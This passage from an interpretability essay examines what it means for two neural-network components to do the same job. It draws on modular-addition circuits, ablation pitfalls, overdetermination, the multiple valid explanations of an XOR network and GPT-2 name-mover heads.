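where $H$ is the amount of information in a layer's activity and $I$ is the mutual information, the amount the two layers share. $R$ is 1 when each layer's activity determines the other's. The similarity of two networks was the average of $R$ over all pairs of layers.

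The team was dissatisfied with this score because a network can score higher against another network than against itself. Suppose the input is two random bits and the task is to return the first. The first layer of a three-layer network keeps both bits, and the other two keep only the first bit. $R$ is 0.5 between a two-bit layer and a one-bit layer, so the network scores 0.78 against itself but 0.83 against a network whose three layers all keep only the first bit.

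Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to get from one layer's activity to the other's. $R$ is 1 for any two layers that give every input a distinct pattern of activity, even if one is near the end of the network's computation and the other is near the start.

The team tried the score on networks it had trained to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and on others trained to return a random but fixed bit for each sequence. The results were hard to interpret, and the team concluded that it had used a proxy for its theory to test a proxy for its prediction.

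### Three senses of "same job"

Two components can do the same job in at least three senses:

- They have the same effect on the output.
- They compute the same function of the input.
- They use the same algorithm, meaning that they reach their results by the same steps.

A duplicate, as defined earlier, must meet the first two conditions but need not meet the third. Components can meet the first without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the first two neurons may have almost the same effect even though they respond to different things. Components can also compute the same function by different algorithms, just as a program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them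 one at a time or by calculating $n(n+1)/2$.

The third sense depends on how much detail the description includes, as a dispute about modular addition shows. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1. A network that adds modulo $p$ typically places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute the sum from these points. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

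The Clock and the Pizza may be two implementations of the same, more abstract algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave one.

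In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that there are two algorithms even at the lower level. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to neurons of a single frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc expected of a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

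The measurements researchers use to identify the algorithm are inconclusive. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial outputs generated by the Pizza's formula, so a good fit is weak evidence for the Clock. A better measure is distance irrelevance, which is low if the correct answer's logit depends heavily on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* all scored above 0.97, which rules out the Pizza. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a third arrangement, shaped like a torus, in networks that receive the two numbers separately. Its neurons respond about equally regardless of the difference, so it would probably score high too.

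### Unlike parts with the same function

Biologists have separate words for similar and dissimilar parts that do the same job. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is an example, because several different triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, reserve "redundancy" for identical elements. (The degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues measure is something else, the freedom to change weights without changing the loss.)

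Knowing whether the parts are identical or different helps predict whether they will still match in new conditions. Identical parts should, but different parts, as Tononi and colleagues point out, may produce different outputs in different contexts.

Networks that do modular addition contain a clear case of degeneracy. In a network with 512 neurons, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and affects the output at the same frequency, so the neurons fall into groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons settle on a single frequency as training proceeds. Each group raises the logit of the correct answer, but the groups are not copies of one another. In a Pizza network, the group with frequency $k$ gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of

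$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a - b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a + b - c)}{p}.$$

The second factor is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The first shrinks when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other on the group's circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The main Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied adds modulo 59 and relies on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table applies the formula to those three groups. A correct answer scores 1 when $a = b$.

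| Frequency | Score of an answer that is 7 too high, when $a = b$ | Score of the correct answer, when $a$ and $b$ differ by 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.62 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The group at frequency 17 barely distinguishes the correct answer from one that is 7 too high, but the other two groups do distinguish them. The frequency-17 group also contributes almost nothing when the two numbers differ by 26. The three groups have the same job in the first sense, since all of them favour the correct answer, but not in the second.

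Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle and deleting the rest of the information about the inputs. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. With one circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. No one could have worked out from the 32.8% alone which additions would fail.

Removing frequencies shows the same dependence on several groups. *Grokking Can Be Steered* studied addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. Removing the two strongest left 83% accuracy in ordinary networks and 91% in networks whose training had spread learning evenly across neurons. Removing the eight strongest left 6% in the ordinary networks and 23% in the others. The remaining frequencies can make up for a small loss, but each covers only some of the cases that a missing one would have handled.

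### Causes that ablation misses

Philosophers of causation have long discussed a similar problem, called overdetermination. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw seems to be a cause. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will miss causes in the same way. The saturated duplicates are an exact example of overdetermination.

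In what philosophers call preemption, one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that single ablations would find the first cause but not the second. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. In the earlier toy network, $C$ takes over completely from $A$, so single ablations miss both.

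Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet found true overdetermination in a large language model. Components that push in the same direction usually share the load, with their effects adding together, so each has some measurable effect.

Mueller recommends also activating a component when it would normally be inactive, to catch causes that ablation misses. If we set $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the output of the saturated-duplicate network rises from 0 to 1, which shows that $A$ can produce the output by itself. But the output also rises from 0 to 1 when we activate $A$ in the inert network, where $A$ never takes the value 1 on the data, or when we activate the silent backup $C$. Activation therefore shows what a component could do to the output, but doesn't show when the component does it.

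### Is there anything to know beyond the tests?

Someone who thinks that tests are enough could argue as follows:

1. A component affects the rest of the network only through the output it passes on.
2. So if two components differ in a way that matters to the network, some intervention would bring the difference out, whether by changing the input, removing a component or exchanging the two.
3. A difference that no intervention could reveal makes no difference to anything the network does or could do.
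4. Therefore, if two components match under every possible intervention, they do the same job, and there is nothing more to find out.

This argument is hard to fault. It even covers the third sense of "same job", because a researcher can intervene on the steps inside a component, if it has any. Mueller also thinks that counterfactual methods are adequate for neural networks if researchers interpret the results correctly. But the argument's conclusion is about every possible intervention, whereas claim 3 is about ablations on one dataset.

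The opposing argument starts from what a researcher actually has:

1. A passed ablation test shows that the loss stayed within a tolerance when someone removed a particular component on particular inputs.
2. An inert component, a duplicate and a backed-up component can all give that result.
3. These cases lead to different results on other inputs or under other interventions.
4. Anyone who knows that two components do the same job can predict at least some of those other results.
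5. Therefore, knowing that a component passed the test is not the same as knowing that another does its job.

The toy networks establish the first three premises. The fourth can't be that a passed test predicts nothing, because passing gives the earlier $3/n$ bound on disagreements without any knowledge of the mechanism. But that bound applies only to the same intervention on the same distribution.

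The defender could also reject the fourth premise, since I may know that two keys open my front door without knowing whether both open the garage. This objection is fair for the first sense of "same job", in which only the effect matters. But it doesn't save the ablation test, because removing one component is like leaving one key at home and finding the door already open, which doesn't show whether the other key works. In the second and third senses, the premise seems right, since anyone who knows that two components compute the same function knows that they will agree on untested inputs.

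The two arguments are therefore compatible. A complete set of interventions would leave nothing out, but nobody can run one on a large network. Understanding the mechanism lets a researcher predict the results of interventions that nobody has run.

### Many explanations of one network

An explanation of the mechanism also has to be tested, and many incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and counted the explanations that met the usual standards.

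The first step was to look for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answer when everything else is removed. The search found 85 with perfect accuracy. The second step was to assign logic gates to the neurons in each circuit, and the gates had to match the neurons' activity from layer to layer. An average of 535.8 assignments worked per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed those neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

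As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

A single neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. We can't determine which label is right from the neuron's activity alone, so we have to look at how the next layer uses its output. If that layer responds differently to 0, 1 and 2, neither label is complete.

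Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible. A network with saturated duplicates really does contain two perfect circuits, one through $A$ and another through $B$. Méloux and colleagues count explanations in different places as incompatible because they describe different causal pathways. For a redundant network, it may be better to conclude that each circuit is an incomplete description. Two circuits can also differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answers. The different algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they assign different intermediate steps to the same network.

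Several explanations can pass the same tests and still disagree about the next intervention, so someone who intends to edit the network needs to know which to believe. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which any explanation will do if it helps people predict and control the network. They also point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. That comparison holds only for explanations that agree about every intervention, including those nobody has tried. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single one out.

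### What a fuller account would state

Each way in which a test can mislead points to something that an account of two components should include.

| What the account should state | A case that shows why |
|---|---|
| What each component reads | Mueller's two neurons have similar effects on some questions but respond to different terms |
| What it computes | $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ read the same number and agree at 0 and 1, but not at 0.5 |
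| What it writes | Two neurons can both compute $x$ but feed different outputs |
| On which inputs the two agree | The groups at frequencies 17 and 3 both favour the correct sum, but the first hardly contributes when the numbers differ by 26 |
| How the rest of the network uses both | One of two identical OR neurons is removable if the next threshold is 1.25 but not if it is 1.75 |
| What happens when either or both change | Removing $A$ changes the output of a backup but not that of a duplicate |

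Measuring the size of a component's effect can't replace these entries. In some of the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant to all the logits. Setting them to zero changed the correct answer's logit considerably, so they looked important. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and replacing these neurons with their average activity changed accuracy by at most 0.003.

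Researchers can check an account by using it to predict the result of an intervention that they didn't use to build it. They should make the prediction before running the experiment, and it should differ from what a rival account predicts. Predicting that the loss will stay the same is a poor test, because several rival accounts predict that too.

Suppose two networks each average the outputs of $A$ and $B$, on inputs of 0 and 1. In the shared-load network, $A$ and $B$ both equal $x$, while in the other, $A = \max(0, x)$ and $B = \max(0, 2x - 1)$. In both, doubling $B$'s outgoing weight makes up for removing $A$, so $B$ gets a perfect substitution score. But if the signal reaching both components is halved, then with $A$ removed and $B$'s outgoing weight doubled, the first network outputs 0.5 for an input of 1 and the second outputs 0, a difference that anyone who has read the weights can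 predict.

The network's input is still 0 or 1 here, and only the signal inside the network has changed to 0.5. Pruning or further training of an earlier layer could change that signal in the same way, so the case is relevant even though 0.5 never occurs in the data.

A correct prediction still doesn't prove the account it came from. If a network uses the Clock algorithm, its accuracy with a single circle won't depend on the difference between the two numbers, and this was true of the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues tested. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, that network was not using the Clock. The test distinguished it from the Pizza network but didn't rule out every algorithm other than the Clock.

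### Two name movers

We can apply the list to two of the name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 9.9, which are good candidates for duplicates.

| Entry | What earlier studies found | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Both attend mostly to the right name | Whether the same earlier signals direct their attention |
| Computes | Both copy the name they attend to, whatever it is | Whether they attend equally strongly, sentence by sentence |
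| Writes | Both raise that name's logit | Whether later heads could tell their outputs apart |
| Agreement | Both copy the right name in sentences with two names | Whether they agree on ordinary text |
| Use by the network | Negative heads respond by suppressing the name, and backup heads by attending to it less | How much of each response is due to 9.6 and how much to 9.9 |
| Changes | Removing both along with 10.0 lowers the logit difference by only 5% | Whether either can replace the other at a fixed scale |

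Suppose a researcher claims that the two heads are duplicates apart from their strength. They are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's removal while processing the same word. The claim then leads to three predictions:

1. After removing 9.6, the researcher finds the factor by which to multiply 9.9 on one set of sentences. The same factor should restore the output on new sentences, and on ordinary text where 9.6 is active.
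2. If the two heads exchange attention patterns but keep copying in their own way, the output should hardly change, once the researcher has allowed for their different strengths.
3. Weakening the S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name, should shift the attention of both heads by the same amount.

When testing the first two predictions, the researcher should hold later heads at their intact values, because backups could otherwise hide a poor match. If the heads instead share this task but do different things elsewhere, the factor should fail on ordinary text. If only the third prediction fails, the heads copy names in the same way but use different signals to find them, so an edit to an earlier layer could disable one head without affecting the other.
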